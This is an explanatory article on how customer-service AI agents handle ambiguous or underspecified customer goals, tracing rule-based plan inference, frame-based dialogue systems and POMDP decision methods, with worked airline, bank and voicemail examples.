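# Multi-step reasoning in customer-facing AI agents: how ambiguous user goals turn replies into planning problems

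## Answering a message and serving a goal

Many businesses now use AI agents to deal with customers who write or call. In this setting, an AI agent is a language model that can read and change the company's records as well as write replies, and that works in several steps until it has resolved the matter or passed the conversation to a human employee (a handover). Customers rarely put everything the agent needs into their first message. For example, a customer might write, "I need to move my flight to Friday." The request is what the message literally asks for, a new date on the ticket. The goal is the outcome the customer is trying to reach, which the message does not state.

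Suppose three people with tickets for Thursday morning send the same message to an airline. One has had a meeting postponed by a day and wants to take the same trip on Friday. For this customer, the agent should look up the booking, Friday's flights on that route and the difference in fare, ask which flight the customer prefers, and change the ticket.

Another customer now has to work on Thursday but must still reach a wedding on Friday afternoon, at any price. For this customer, arrival times matter more than dates. The agent should also search connections and nearby airports, and ask where the customer has to be and by what time. If every Friday flight is full or lands too late, the right ticket is for a flight late on Thursday night, even though the request was to move to Friday.

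One customer who asks to change a flight date no longer wants to go, assumes that the airline will refund nothing, and hopes that a later date will leave time to find a way out of the trip. Changing the date as requested would be a mistake. The agent should look up what the airline refunds on a cancellation, ask whether the customer still wants to travel, and cancel the booking if not.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, draws much the same distinction between a user's "immediate desires" and the "final goals" behind them. It warns against reading a request too literally or too liberally. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several.

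### What a message can leave open

A request is underspecified when it leaves out information the agent needs to choose the right action. Whether it does so depends on the circumstances as well as the wording. For example, "my flight" is clear from a customer with one booking but underspecified from a customer with two. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses this dependence on circumstances to distinguish underspecification from ambiguity, which is a property of the words themselves, and points out that each interpretation of a request may require a different sequence of actions.

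An ambiguous reference is the simplest gap to close. If a customer mentions a flight, the agent can often tell which one they mean because only one in the booking system fits. If two fit, the agent can ask whether the customer means the flight to Lisbon or the one home. People don't always ask so directly. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people with language models on dialogues in which an architect tells a builder where to put blocks. The people rarely asked clarifying questions about the ambiguous words, and unresolved ambiguities spread through the conversation until someone had to clear them up.

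Missing details are nearly as easy to handle. The message about Friday gives no departure time, but the agent can ask for that and several other details in one question, provided the customer knows them. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, notes that users in company settings may not know which details the work requires. Some gaps don't need a question. An airline's agent can book the right Friday flight without knowing whether the customer prefers a window seat. *LHAW* ran agents on the incomplete tasks and classed a gap as outcome-critical only if the agents consistently failed. It classed the other gaps as divergent or benign, depending on how the runs ended.

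The question-answering taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) has one type for expressions that lack an expected component and another for words and references that could mean more than one thing. An unstated purpose is harder to catch because a request such as "Move my flight to Friday" can look complete without it. In *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2021) print part of a telephone call between a human travel agent and a client. The agent asks which day in May the client wants to travel, and the client replies that there is a meeting from the 12th to the 15th. The reply does not give a travel date, but the agent can infer that the flight should be on the 11th, since people like to arrive the day before. A customer typing into a chat window may not volunteer the purpose as this client did. One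 question would bring it out ("Is there a time you have to be there by?"), but the agent must first suspect that there is something to ask about.

A customer may ask for several things at once, such as moving a flight to another date, adding a bag and refunding a seat fee. When each request is clear, the agent has nothing to ask the customer, but it still has to handle the requests in the right order. If the airline refunds seat fees only on the original flight, an agent that changes the date first loses the customer's refund.

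The business rules, the company's written policy on what the agent may do, can also forbid what the customer wants. For example, some fares allow no changes. The agent has to find the rule, tell the customer, and then look for a permitted way to reach the same goal or hand the conversation over. Asking the customer a question helps only if it reveals a goal that a different, permitted action would serve.

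Some customers have not yet decided what they want. Later in the same telephone call, the agent starts to offer return flights on May 15th, and the client interrupts to ask what day of the week that is. After learning that it is a Friday, the client "would consider staying there an extra day til Sunday". No opening question could have revealed that preference, because the client did not have it yet. The agent has to supply information, such as dates, times and prices, and be willing to drop its current search. Researchers have started to test for this. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) is a benchmark of miscommunication and of users whose intent changes.

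### Three designs of business chatbot

The oldest design still in wide use treats a conversation as a form to fill in. In 1977 Daniel Bobrow and colleagues at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center published GUS, the Genial Understander System. According to their abstract, the program acted as a travel agent for a client who wanted a simple return trip to a single city in California, and it relied on a "sympathetic and highly cooperative human" (reproduced in Maas's 2022 Stanford lecture *Dialog system design*).

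*Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how these programs work. The program fills in a frame, a form for one kind of task, with slots such as origin, destination and departure date. It extracts from each message the domain (such as air travel or alarm clocks), the intent (the task the user wants done) and any slot values. The simplest versions use handwritten patterns that match "wake me up", "set an alarm" and "get me up" to the same intent; most later ones use a trained classifier. The program then asks a question for each empty slot, and when the frame is full it queries a database and reports back.

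This can look quite attentive. In the GUS transcript, the client says he must be in San Diego before ten in the morning, and the program proposes a flight that lands at 9.15. It can do so because it has a place for arrival time, though not for the reason he must be there by ten.

The design spread slowly and then very widely. By around 2010 it had reached phones, including in Apple's Siri, and Maas describes Amazon's Alexa as roughly following it. Between 2013 and 2017, a wave of services such as GoButler, Magic and Facebook M tried to overcome its limits. They promised to do anything a user asked, with human operators doing the work, and hoped to gather enough data to automate most of it. According to Maas, the data could not cover every possible task, and acting on a request was often complicated enough to need a person. The experiment led to narrow assistants for particular services.

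Given the message about Friday, an intent-and-slot bot classifies it as a flight change, fills in the new date, asks for the booking reference and a departure time, and makes the change. It handles missing details well, since asking for them is what the form is for. It also has a way to handle some doubt. Jurafsky and Martin describe spoken systems that reject what they heard when confidence is low, ask the caller to confirm it when confidence is somewhat higher, and go ahead without confirming when it is very high. But that is doubt about which words the caller spoke. For the wedding guest, and for the customer who wants to be rid of the trip, the bot can get every slot right and still do the wrong thing. (Other researchers of the same period tried to infer a speaker's plan from the utterance, but businesses took up the form.)

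The next design has a language model answer from the company's own documents. The company first splits its help pages and policies into passages and indexes them. When a message arrives, software searches the index for the closest passages and gives them to the model with the message, and the model writes an answer based on them. This works however the customer words the question, and for plain questions it may be all a business needs. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Schluntz and Zhang, advises that for many applications a single well-prepared call to a model, with retrieval and some examples, is usually enough.

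A retrieval system will treat the message "I need to move my flight to Friday" as a plain question, though it isn't one. The system finds the page on changing flights and replies with the fee and where to click. Every customer who sends this message gets the same reply. The reply is accurate and on topic, and it changes nothing in the airline's systems, so there is nothing to undo until the customer acts on it.

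The model could ask the user to clarify, but models seldom do. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave models ambiguous and unambiguous questions, sometimes to answer and sometimes only to judge for ambiguity. The models often recognised an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but when told to answer, they overwhelmingly did so without asking for clarification. Adding retrieved documents made the questions easier to answer and the models even less likely to ask. These were general questions, not support messages, but the result ought to worry anyone running a help-page bot, because a passage that answers one reading of a message gives the model a reason to stop looking for others.

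OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model controls the steps of the work, and excludes simple chatbots. An agent runs in a loop. The software gives the model its instructions, including the business rules, along with the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model reasons through intermediate steps, then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured command such as "fetch the booking with this reference". The software runs any tool call, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A reply stops the loop until the customer writes back. An error or a limit on the number of turns can also end it.

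Some tool calls only read data, such as a booking or a list of fares. Others, called write actions, change something in the business's systems, such as a ticket or a refund. Schluntz and Zhang think customer support suits agents well because it needs both conversation and action, and they stress that each tool result gives the agent "ground truth" from outside the model. Many real designs fall between the types. The example bot in Anthropic's *Before building with Claude* sells car insurance. It uses product information that may have to be retrieved, adapts its questions to the customer's answers, and submits the details to a system that generates a quote.

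At every turn of the loop the agent may look something up, ask, act or hand over, so an unclear goal no longer has to end in a wrong form or a generic page. The loop does not ensure, however, that the agent notices the goal is unclear. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts their responses to vague queries into three classes: asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed a problem. A stated assumption does little harm in a written report because the reader can reject it, but when an agent acts on an assumption by changing a ticket, the customer learns of it only after the change.

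Good results can hide this weakness. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites while receiving images from a user's first-person view. Four models made 112 scored runs on 28 tasks that called for clarification, and 78 runs ended with the right result. Reviewers examined those 78 runs up to the moment the agent selected the item it kept. In three, the agent had received an answer that settled which item the user meant. In three more, the agent already had enough evidence to tell, and three were unclear. In the other 69, at least two readings were still open and called for different choices, and the agent picked one that happened to be right. Scoring only the final results would count all 69 as successes. These tasks resemble shopping, and an agent working for an airline or a bank would have different opportunities to guess.

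To test whether an agent asks good questions, researchers need a customer who knows something the agent does not. For this they use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a customer with a hidden goal, which sometimes also serves for training. Some studies use simpler substitutes. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a fixed script that pairs a trigger phrase such as "Sort Order" with a set reply, "Sort in descending order". *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes details such as colour or material from half of the tasks in a simulated shop, and reveals the full original goal as soon as the agent flags the task as ambiguous. This tests whether the agent notices that something is missing, but not whether it would have found the right question, because any flag reveals the full goal. A language model playing the customer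 can limit its answers to what the agent asks for, but it sometimes strays from its instructions.

Model developers want agents to clarify ambiguous requests but also to avoid unnecessary questions, and these aims can conflict. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It says the model should work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about the user's intent, and ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the model should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Askell and Carlsmith want clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", and they list asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the habits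 that make Claude annoying. An agent should therefore ask rarely, and it needs to plan to identify when a question is necessary.

### Choosing a step for where it leads

In customer service, planning means choosing steps based on the outcomes they lead to, while the customer's goal is still uncertain and some steps cannot be undone. A plan is an ordered set of these steps, including questions and lookups, and the agent revises the plan as it learns more.

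Three customers each ask an airline's agent to move a £200 ticket to Friday, which costs £30 more. The airline refunds £150 if a customer cancels an unchanged ticket, and nothing if the ticket has already been changed. If the agent makes the change at once, a customer whose meeting was postponed gets what they need without an extra message. A wedding guest may now have a flight that lands too late. A customer who no longer wanted to travel has paid £30 and lost the £150 refund, which later clarification can't recover. If the agent first asks, "Do you still need to travel, and is there a time you have to arrive by?", each customer has one more message to answer, but nobody loses money through a mistaken change.

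Whether the question is worth asking depends equally on how common the other two customers are and on the airline's rules. A system can estimate whether to ask by assigning probabilities to the possible goals (its belief) and calculating the value of an answer. If the airline let customers reverse any change free of charge within a day, the agent could reasonably move the ticket, report what it had done and wait for an objection. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it has write access, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake, and to use the rating to trigger a pause for checks. This is sound advice, but the rating applies to a tool, and the same date change is harmless for one customer and ruinous for another, so the agent still has to find out which customer it is talking to.

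Four questions reveal the planning problem in a support conversation. They apply to both a 1980 railway clerk program and a bank's support agent in 2026, and the flight example illustrates them.

1. What is unknown? Possibly which booking the customer means, certainly which departure, and above all why Friday.
2. Who or what can reveal it? The booking system can show the first and the fare rules can show what each choice would cost, but only the customer knows the reason.
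3. Which step cannot be undone? The date change, because it wipes out the £150. Looking things up and asking are both safe, apart from the customer's patience.
4. What must the plan therefore contain? A look at the booking and the fare rules, then a question about the purpose of the trip, both before any write action. After that the plan branches, and on one of the branches the agent never touches the date.

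## A railway clerk program that inferred travellers' plans

James Allen and Raymond Perrault were among the researchers who tried to write programs that infer a speaker's plan. Their 1980 article "Analyzing Intention in Utterances", in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, models the clerk at a train station's information booth. A traveller asks when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk replies, "3:15 at gate 7." The traveller did not ask about the gate, but Allen and Perrault wanted a program that would mention it, as a good clerk does, because the traveller probably plans to board the train and needs to know where to go.

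In their explanation, the clerk works out what the traveller is trying to do. Someone who asks when a train leaves probably plans to board it. To do that, the traveller has to be at the right gate at the right time, and a person who needs to ask the time may well not know the gate.

The philosopher Paul Grice had described the general idea, which he called the cooperative principle, in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). People expect one another's contributions to suit the purpose of the conversation and to contain as much information as that purpose requires and no more. By that standard, "3:15" is too little for someone about to catch a train, and a list of every stop on the line would be too much. Grice offered no procedure for finding the purpose, but Allen and Perrault's program provides one for a single small setting.

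### Speaking as a planned action

The method comes from automated planning. A planning program describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can succeed, and its effects, which hold afterwards. Given a goal, the program looks for an action that achieves it, then for actions that bring about any missing preconditions, and works backwards until no preconditions are missing.

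*Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) treats utterances as actions that a person can plan alongside physical ones, because a request or a statement changes what the listener believes or wants. It covers only requests, statements and questions, in conversations where both sides cooperate on a fixed task such as buying something, and leaves out obligations and feelings.

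In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, Perrault and Allen define informing someone of a fact as an action with two preconditions: the speaker knows the fact and wants the listener to know it. Its effect is that the listener knows the fact. Its body, the means by which it works, is that the listener recognises what the speaker wants them to know, though they must still decide to believe it. Requesting has the same structure. Its effect is that the listener wants to do something, and its body is that the listener recognises that the speaker wants them to do it. A question is a request to be told something.

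A traveller asking for a gate cannot plan for the clerk to say "gate 8", because that would require already knowing the gate. Cohen and Perrault therefore distinguish between believing that the train leaves from gate 8, believing that it leaves from some gate, and believing that another person knows which gate it is. Only the last gives the traveller a reason to ask that person. Perrault and Allen add a version of informing in which the traveller's plan leaves the fact unspecified and the clerk supplies it.

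A listener can then reason backwards through the planning. If a person wants to perform an action, they plausibly want its effect. If they want an action's precondition to hold, they plausibly want to perform the action. With each rule, the program moves from "the clerk believes the traveller wants X" to "the clerk believes the traveller wants Y". These inferences are guesses, and some conflict. When someone wants to know whether a thing is true, the program can infer by one rule that they want it to be true, and by another that they want it to be false.

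### From a question about the time to an answer about the gate

The program infers a traveller's plan from both the sentence just spoken and its expectations about why people come to a station booth. These expectations are that people come either to board a train, which requires being at the departure gate at the departure time, or to meet one, which requires being where the train arrives when it arrives. The steps for the Montreal question run roughly as follows.

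1. The parser identifies the literal act. The traveller is asking the clerk to tell them the departure time of the Montreal train.
2. The effect of those words is that the clerk recognises a wish. Recognising a wish is the body of a request, so the traveller is making a request.
3. The effect of a request is that the clerk wants to do something, and an agent has to want an action before performing it. The traveller therefore wants the clerk to tell them the time.
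4. The effect of telling is knowing, so the traveller wants to know the departure time.
5. Being at the gate at that time is a precondition of boarding, so the traveller may want to board the train.
6. The chain now meets one of the expectations. The boarding plan contains a departure time and the meeting plan does not, so the program joins the chain to the boarding plan.
7. The program searches the boarding plan for obstacles, and finds that the traveller needs both the time and the gate.
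8. The clerk gives both.

Several rules can apply at almost any of these points, so the program rates each partial plan and extends the best one first. According to Perrault and Allen, a plan's rating drops if it contains an action the person can't perform, or one whose effects already hold or are unwanted. Incompatible inferences from the same point split its rating. Expectations also matter a good deal. "Can you reach the salt?" is normally a request for the salt. But if an employer announces a wish to know how many applicants in a room can write a sort/merge program, then asks each one, "Can you write a sort/merge?", the literal question fits that plan, and the employer does not want a program written on the spot.

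Allen and Perrault's *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* defines an obstacle as a goal that the speaker cannot easily achieve without help. Walking to the gate is part of the plan, but it is not an obstacle because the traveller can do it unaided. Knowing the time is an obstacle, since the traveller asked for it. Knowing the gate is also one, because the clerk knows it and nothing suggests that the traveller does. The program follows Grice's "no more" by adding only facts that the plan needs and the traveller seems to lack.

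Human clerks do this imperfectly. In a conversation that Horrigan recorded at a Toronto station in the 1970s, a passenger said only, "The eight-fifty to Montreal?" The clerk confirmed the train and added that it left from gate seven. The passenger then had to ask where gate seven was.

Allen and Perrault also show why it matters how the clerk arrived at a goal. Suppose a traveller asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" and the clerk answers, "Yes, at 3:15." The clerk may have taken this as a real yes-or-no question and added the time to be helpful, or may have concluded that the traveller was requesting the time and expected the clerk to see that. If the clerk cannot give the time, a plain "No" is enough for the yes-or-no question, but a traveller who requested the time should also get a reason. Similarly, a customer who asks a support agent "Can you refund this?" is requesting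 a refund, and is likely to find a bare "No" rude.

The clerk does not know the traveller's purpose or which facts the traveller lacks. The traveller could reveal both, and the timetable supplies the rest. None of the clerk's steps is hard to undo, because the clerk only talks. If the traveller already knew the gate, the extra words waste a second or two. The clerk can therefore guess and give a slightly longer answer without first asking a clarifying question. A wrong guess is riskier for an agent that can change a ticket, because acting on it may cost the customer a refund.

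### Customers whose plans rest on a false belief

Allen's program uses a single set of facts about how actions work and assumes that both the clerk and the traveller believe them. Pollack objected to this assumption in 1986, in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors*. People often ask questions because they are wrong about something. A listener who assumes they share the same knowledge may fail to find their plan, or may find it and help them carry it out even though it cannot work.

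One of her examples comes from computer mail. A user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks, "How can I set the permissions on it to faculty-read only?" The literal answer is a command that sets those permissions. But Tom is the system manager, and file permissions do not restrict system managers. Giving the user only the command would do more harm than refusing to answer, because the user would believe the file was private while Tom could still read it.

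Pollack treats a plan as a state of mind. To have a plan, a person must believe that they can perform each action in it and that the actions will produce the goal, and must intend to perform them for that purpose. These beliefs may be false, so the listener looks for mismatches between the beliefs behind the question and their own. If the action is impossible, as it would be if the mail system had no faculty-read setting, the listener can help by saying so and suggesting another way to keep Tom out, such as a password-protected directory. In Tom's case the action is possible but does not lead to the goal, and Pollack calls such a plan ill-formed.

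A good correction also depends on why the person is mistaken. If the user knows that system managers can read everything but not that Tom is one, the reply should be about Tom's job. If the user knows Tom's job but not the exception for system managers, the reply should be about file permissions. Pollack's method finds the second explanation by taking a rule that the listener holds ("this setting keeps out anyone who is neither in the group nor the system manager") and deleting one condition. If the shortened rule would explain the question, the listener can attribute that rule to the user.

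Sometimes the listener can find no such belief. Pollack imagines a person who wants to talk to Kathy and so needs to find out how to stand on their head. She calls this question incoherent because the listener cannot tell what the plan is, and she considers "Huh?" a reasonable reply in many contexts. But a person who wants to talk to Kathy and asks, "Do you know the phone number at the hospital?" has an understandable plan even if Kathy has already gone home. The listener should mention that she has left, since the number alone would lead the person to call the wrong place.

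The airline customer who asks for a later date, assuming that a cancellation refunds nothing, is in the same position as the user with the mail file. The date change will succeed and leave the customer worse off. This case is harder than Pollack's because her questioners both state their goals, while the airline customer states neither the goal nor the belief, so the agent has to suspect both. Pollack's program, SPIRIT, also assumes that its own information is complete and correct. She considered this reasonable for a question-answering system, but a support agent's records can be out of date, and then the customer may be right.

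### Why businesses took up the form

Plan inference mostly stayed in research while businesses used intent-and-slot systems. The difficulties are visible in the method itself.

Someone has to write down every action with its preconditions and effects. There were few at the station booth, which Perrault and Allen chose because its conversations were short and served a limited set of goals. An airline would need entries for rebooking, cancelling, adding bags and refunding seats, with the fare rules written into the preconditions. It would have to revise those entries whenever a rule changed. To catch false beliefs, it would also need a list of the ways customers misunderstand the rules. Pollack implemented only a few key examples in SPIRIT. By comparison, a form for changing flights needs a few slots and some sample phrases.

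The search also takes a lot of computation. Perrault and Allen use seven inferences to get from "Can you reach the salt?" to a request to pass it. If just two rules applied at each step, there would be 128 possible chains, and their rules can also apply at several levels, such as what the speaker wants and what the speaker wants the listener to recognise. Ratings let the program put off unpromising chains, but somebody must tune them. Perrault and Allen thought it almost certain that an efficient system would short-cut many inferences, but doubted that it could avoid search entirely when the phrasing was unusual.

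Businesses would have met a worse problem, because one message can fit many plans. A person who asks when the Montreal train leaves might be seeing off a friend, but the clerk program expects only two purposes and can usually choose between them. "I need to move my flight to Friday" fits a postponed meeting, a wedding and an unwanted trip equally well, and better rules would not tell these customers apart because they all use the same words. The program would give the three plans similar ratings, which do not reflect how much harm a wrong choice would do. A form also misses the customer's purpose, but it is cheap and predictable.

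### Hidden goals and language models

In November, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) returned to the problem in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, using language models instead of inference rules. In their running example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once with all the money in the customer's checking account and triggers overdraft fees.

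They define the fault using sets of facts. The specified goals are the facts the customer asked the agent to bring about, here only that the rent is paid. The true goals also include the card and the date. A specification is misaligned if the agent could take some sequence of actions, starting from the real situation, that achieves every specified goal but not every true one. The definition covers what the agent could do, so a request can be misaligned even if the agent happens to get it right.

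To test models on this, Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 puzzles in five domains from a competition for planning programs, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each puzzle had two to six true goals, and they removed one to five of these from the agent's list. They also added two to four facts to the person's description of the starting situation that were not true in the agent's, so the person's plan worked only in the situation the person imagined, much as in Pollack's cases. The model received the action definitions, both descriptions of the situation, the agent's incomplete list of goals and the person's plan. It had to name all of the true goals and nothing else.

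This task is easier than the clerk's in one respect, because the model does not have to infer the plan. It has to decide which results of the plan the person cares about. For example, paying the rent by card also raises the card balance, but the customer only wants the rent paid.

The models did poorly. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest, named between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the domain, with the better of two prompts. It got the complete list right in only 12% to 52% of the puzzles, and Gemma-4-26B did so in 4% to 31%. None of the models asked a question, but the prompt told them to list the goals and gave them nobody to ask, so this is weak evidence about how they would treat a customer. Su and Cardie provide better evidence, finding that models recognise ambiguous questions and answer them anyway.

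In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to write questions. A simulated user that had the list of true goals answered them, and the models tried again. Here is how often three of the pairings got the whole list right, using the same prompt with and without the answers:

| Model and domain | Without answers | With answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stacking blocks | 13% | 42% |
| Qwen, stacking blocks | 19% | 27% |
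| Qwen, planetary rovers | 52% | 37% |

Gemma's gain is large, but it is hard to credit to good questions, because the simulated user often just listed the goals. At other times the user gave wrong or misleading answers, which may explain some of the losses. After the exchange, Qwen included goals that the person did not have in 36% of its answers, up from 11%. The two experiments also cover slightly different sets of puzzles, because some runs did not finish. In a bank, an invented goal could do as much damage as a missing one. An agent could empty a customer's account by wrongly concluding that they want the rent paid early, or by failing to consider the payment date at all.

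The models were fairly small open-weight ones, and formal puzzles are very different from customers' messages, so the scores are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. But language models have removed much of the work that made plan inference impractical. A model can suggest a wedding, a postponed meeting or an unwanted trip as the reason for moving a flight without anyone first writing these into a library. It can also handle "the eight-fifty to Montreal?" without a rule for such fragments, and can guess at the false belief behind a strange question.

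The clerk program could find an obstacle because it held the timetable and the boarding requirements, but an airline's agent has to look up the equivalent in the fare rules. It also has to choose between explanations that the message supports equally well. In the rent example, a question takes the customer a few seconds and a wrong guess costs an overdraft fee, but most customers who ask a bank to pay a bill may want it paid now and would find the question a nuisance. The clerk program's ratings could not settle whether to ask, because they ranked plans and were never meant to supply probabilities or the consequences of asking or guessing wrong.

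## A voicemail system that decides when to ask

A system can work out whether a question is worth asking if it has a probability for each thing the person may want and a score for how good or bad each outcome would be. Researchers who built telephone systems in the 2000s supplied both, mainly because their systems often misheard callers. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) puts the error rate of speech recognition at 20–30% for all but trivial tasks, and reprints a call in which one error ruined the rest of the conversation. A flight-booking system asked for the caller's full name and heard "Athens in Akron". It then asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or in Greece. When the caller said "Neither", the system repeated the question. The caller then said "Georgia", and the system started to book a flight from Athens.

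That system kept a single guess about what the caller had said and carried on from it. Jason Williams and Steve Young described an alternative in a 2007 article, "Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems", and introduced it with a voicemail system small enough to work through by hand.

### One message, two possible wishes

After a message plays, the caller wants it either saved or deleted, but the system can't observe which. The system can save the message, delete it, or ask, though it may misrecognize the answer.

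A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a way of writing down a problem like this. It has six main parts:

- The states are the ways things might really be. Here there are two: the caller wants the message saved, or wants it deleted. The system cannot see which is true, which is why the process is only partially observable.
- The actions are what the system can do: ask, save or delete.
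- The transition probabilities give the chance that an action changes the state. Asking leaves the caller's wish as it was. Saving or deleting brings up the next message, about which the caller has a new wish.
- The observations are what the system perceives after acting, with a probability for each one in each state. After asking, it hears "save" or "delete".
- The rewards are numbers for how good each action is in each state.
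- The belief is the probability that the system assigns to each state, beginning with an initial belief before the caller has spoken.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The full definition also has a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The calculation below leaves it out and covers a single message, with these figures:

| | Caller wants "save" | Caller wants "delete" |
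|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Chance of hearing "save" after asking | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of hearing "delete" after asking | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Reward for asking | −1 | −1 |
| Reward for saving | +5 | −10 |
| Reward for deleting | −20 | +5 |

The penalty for a wrong deletion is twice that for a wrong save because a caller can delete an unwanted message later but cannot recover a lost one.

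After each action and observation, the system revises its belief with this formula:

b′(s′) = η · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

In this formula, b(s) is the old probability of state s, and b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′ after the system takes action a and observes o. The sum gives the probability of s′ before the observation, allowing for any change the action caused. P(o | s′, a) is the chance of observing o if s′ is the true state, and η rescales the results to add up to 1. Since asking does not change the caller's wish, the sum equals the old probability, b(s′).

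Suppose the system asks and hears "save". The probability that the caller wants to save the message and the system hears "save" is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. The probability that the caller wants to delete it and the system hears "save" is 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105. The total chance of hearing "save" is therefore 0.625, and the system's belief that the caller wants to save rises to 0.52 / 0.625 = 0.832. If the system hears "delete" instead, the two probabilities are 0.13 and 0.245, and that belief falls to 0.347.

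### What a question is worth

If b is the system's belief that the caller wants the message saved, then saving has an expected reward of 5b − 10(1 − b), or 15b − 10, and deleting has one of 5 − 25b. At the initial belief of 0.65, these are −0.25 for saving and −11.25 for deleting, so a system that cannot ask should save the message.

Now suppose it may ask exactly one question before acting.

1. With probability 0.625 it hears "save". It saves the message, which at a belief of 0.832 is worth 2.48.
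2. With probability 0.375 it hears "delete". At a belief of 0.347, saving is worth −4.80 and deleting −3.67, so it deletes.
3. The average is 0.625 × 2.48 − 0.375 × 3.67, or about 0.175. After subtracting 1 for the question, the plan is worth about −0.83.

The answer improves the result by 0.425, from −0.25 to 0.175, but asking carries a penalty of 1. A system that looks one step ahead will therefore save the message without asking.

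The plan loses most of its value after the system hears "delete". The caller probably wants the message deleted, but there is still a 35% chance that they don't, and a wrong deletion has a reward of −20. The system's belief in "save" is now close to 0.375, the point at which saving and deleting are equally bad. If it may ask again, it hears "delete" a second time with probability 0.527. Its belief in "save" then falls to 0.132, and deleting has an expected reward of 1.71. Otherwise it hears "save", the belief rises to 0.586, and saving has an expected reward of −1.21. After subtracting 1 for the question, the average is −0.67, which is much better than the −3.67 expected from deleting immediately.

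Asking a second question after hearing "save" would be a waste, because saving would still be the better action even if the system then heard "delete". Its belief that the user wants to save would be 0.586. The best plan with up to two questions is to ask, save on hearing "save", and ask again on hearing "delete". This plan's expected value is −1 + 0.625 × 2.48 − 0.375 × 0.67, or about +0.30.

| Plan | Expected value | Deletes a message the caller wanted | Keeps a message the caller didn't want |
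|---|---|---|---|
| Save at once | −0.25 | never | 35% of calls |
| Ask once, then act | −0.83 | 13% | 10.5% |
| Ask, and ask again on hearing "delete" | +0.30 | 2.6% | 18% |

So the system asks when it plans, but not when it looks only one step ahead. The first question is worth asking only because the system can ask another if the answer leaves the caller's wish in doubt. By the one-step calculation, a question is worth asking only if its penalty is below 0.43. With the option of a second question, that limit rises to about 1.40. Allowing a third question, for callers whose first two answers sounded like "delete" and then "save", raises the value only to about +0.37. The value would be 5 if the caller's wish were certain, so most of the possible gain can't be achieved on a line this noisy.

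The system does not know whether the caller wants to save or delete a message. Only the caller can tell it, and its speech recogniser is wrong 20–30% of the time. The system cannot undo a deletion. The plan must therefore include a question, a rule for when to repeat it, and a higher standard of evidence for deleting than for saving.

### Horvitz's thresholds

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had published a simpler rule for the same choice in 1999. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and could offer to put a meeting in the calendar. A classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability p that the user wanted this. The program then chose between acting, asking and doing nothing according to which had the highest expected utility. For acting, that is

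p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, ¬G)

where u(A, G) is the value of acting when the user has the goal and u(A, ¬G) the value of acting when they do not. Doing nothing and asking have formulas of the same form. Each formula gives a straight line as p goes from 0 to 1, and the points where the lines cross are thresholds. The program does nothing when p is low, asks when it is in the middle and acts when it is high. The thresholds move with circumstances. For example, an unwanted interruption costs more when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then need a higher probability before it acts.

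Voicemail fits this scheme if acting means deleting the message and doing nothing means leaving it saved. But Horvitz's rule needs two fixed values for asking, one for users who have the goal and one for users who don't, and the rule doesn't work out what the answer would change. If the designer takes those values from the plan with exactly one question, asking is worth −0.5 to callers who want to delete and −1 to callers who want to save, and the rule starts asking when the chance of "delete" reaches 39%. With the two-question plan, the values are −4.35 and +2.8, and the rule starts asking at 28%. The actual chance is 35%, so whether the system asks depends on how much planning went into the values beforehand.

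The rule is still worth keeping because it takes little compute, is easy to inspect and works well enough when one answer resolves the ambiguity. For example, the airline customer would lose £180 by changing the ticket instead of cancelling it. If the airline values the nuisance of one extra message at £2, and customers answer clearly, the agent should ask whenever more than about 1% of the people who send the same request would face that loss.

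LookOut also had an alternative to asking. When it could not find a day and time in an email, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly when the goal is uncertain. An airline's agent might similarly show Friday's flights without changing the ticket.

### Bus passengers in Pittsburgh

In simulations, belief and planning improved performance. Williams's 2010 chapter describes a ticket-booking system for three cities that scores +10 for the right ticket, −10 for a wrong one and −1 for each question. As recognition errors increased, a POMDP system outperformed one that tracked a single guess by a growing margin.

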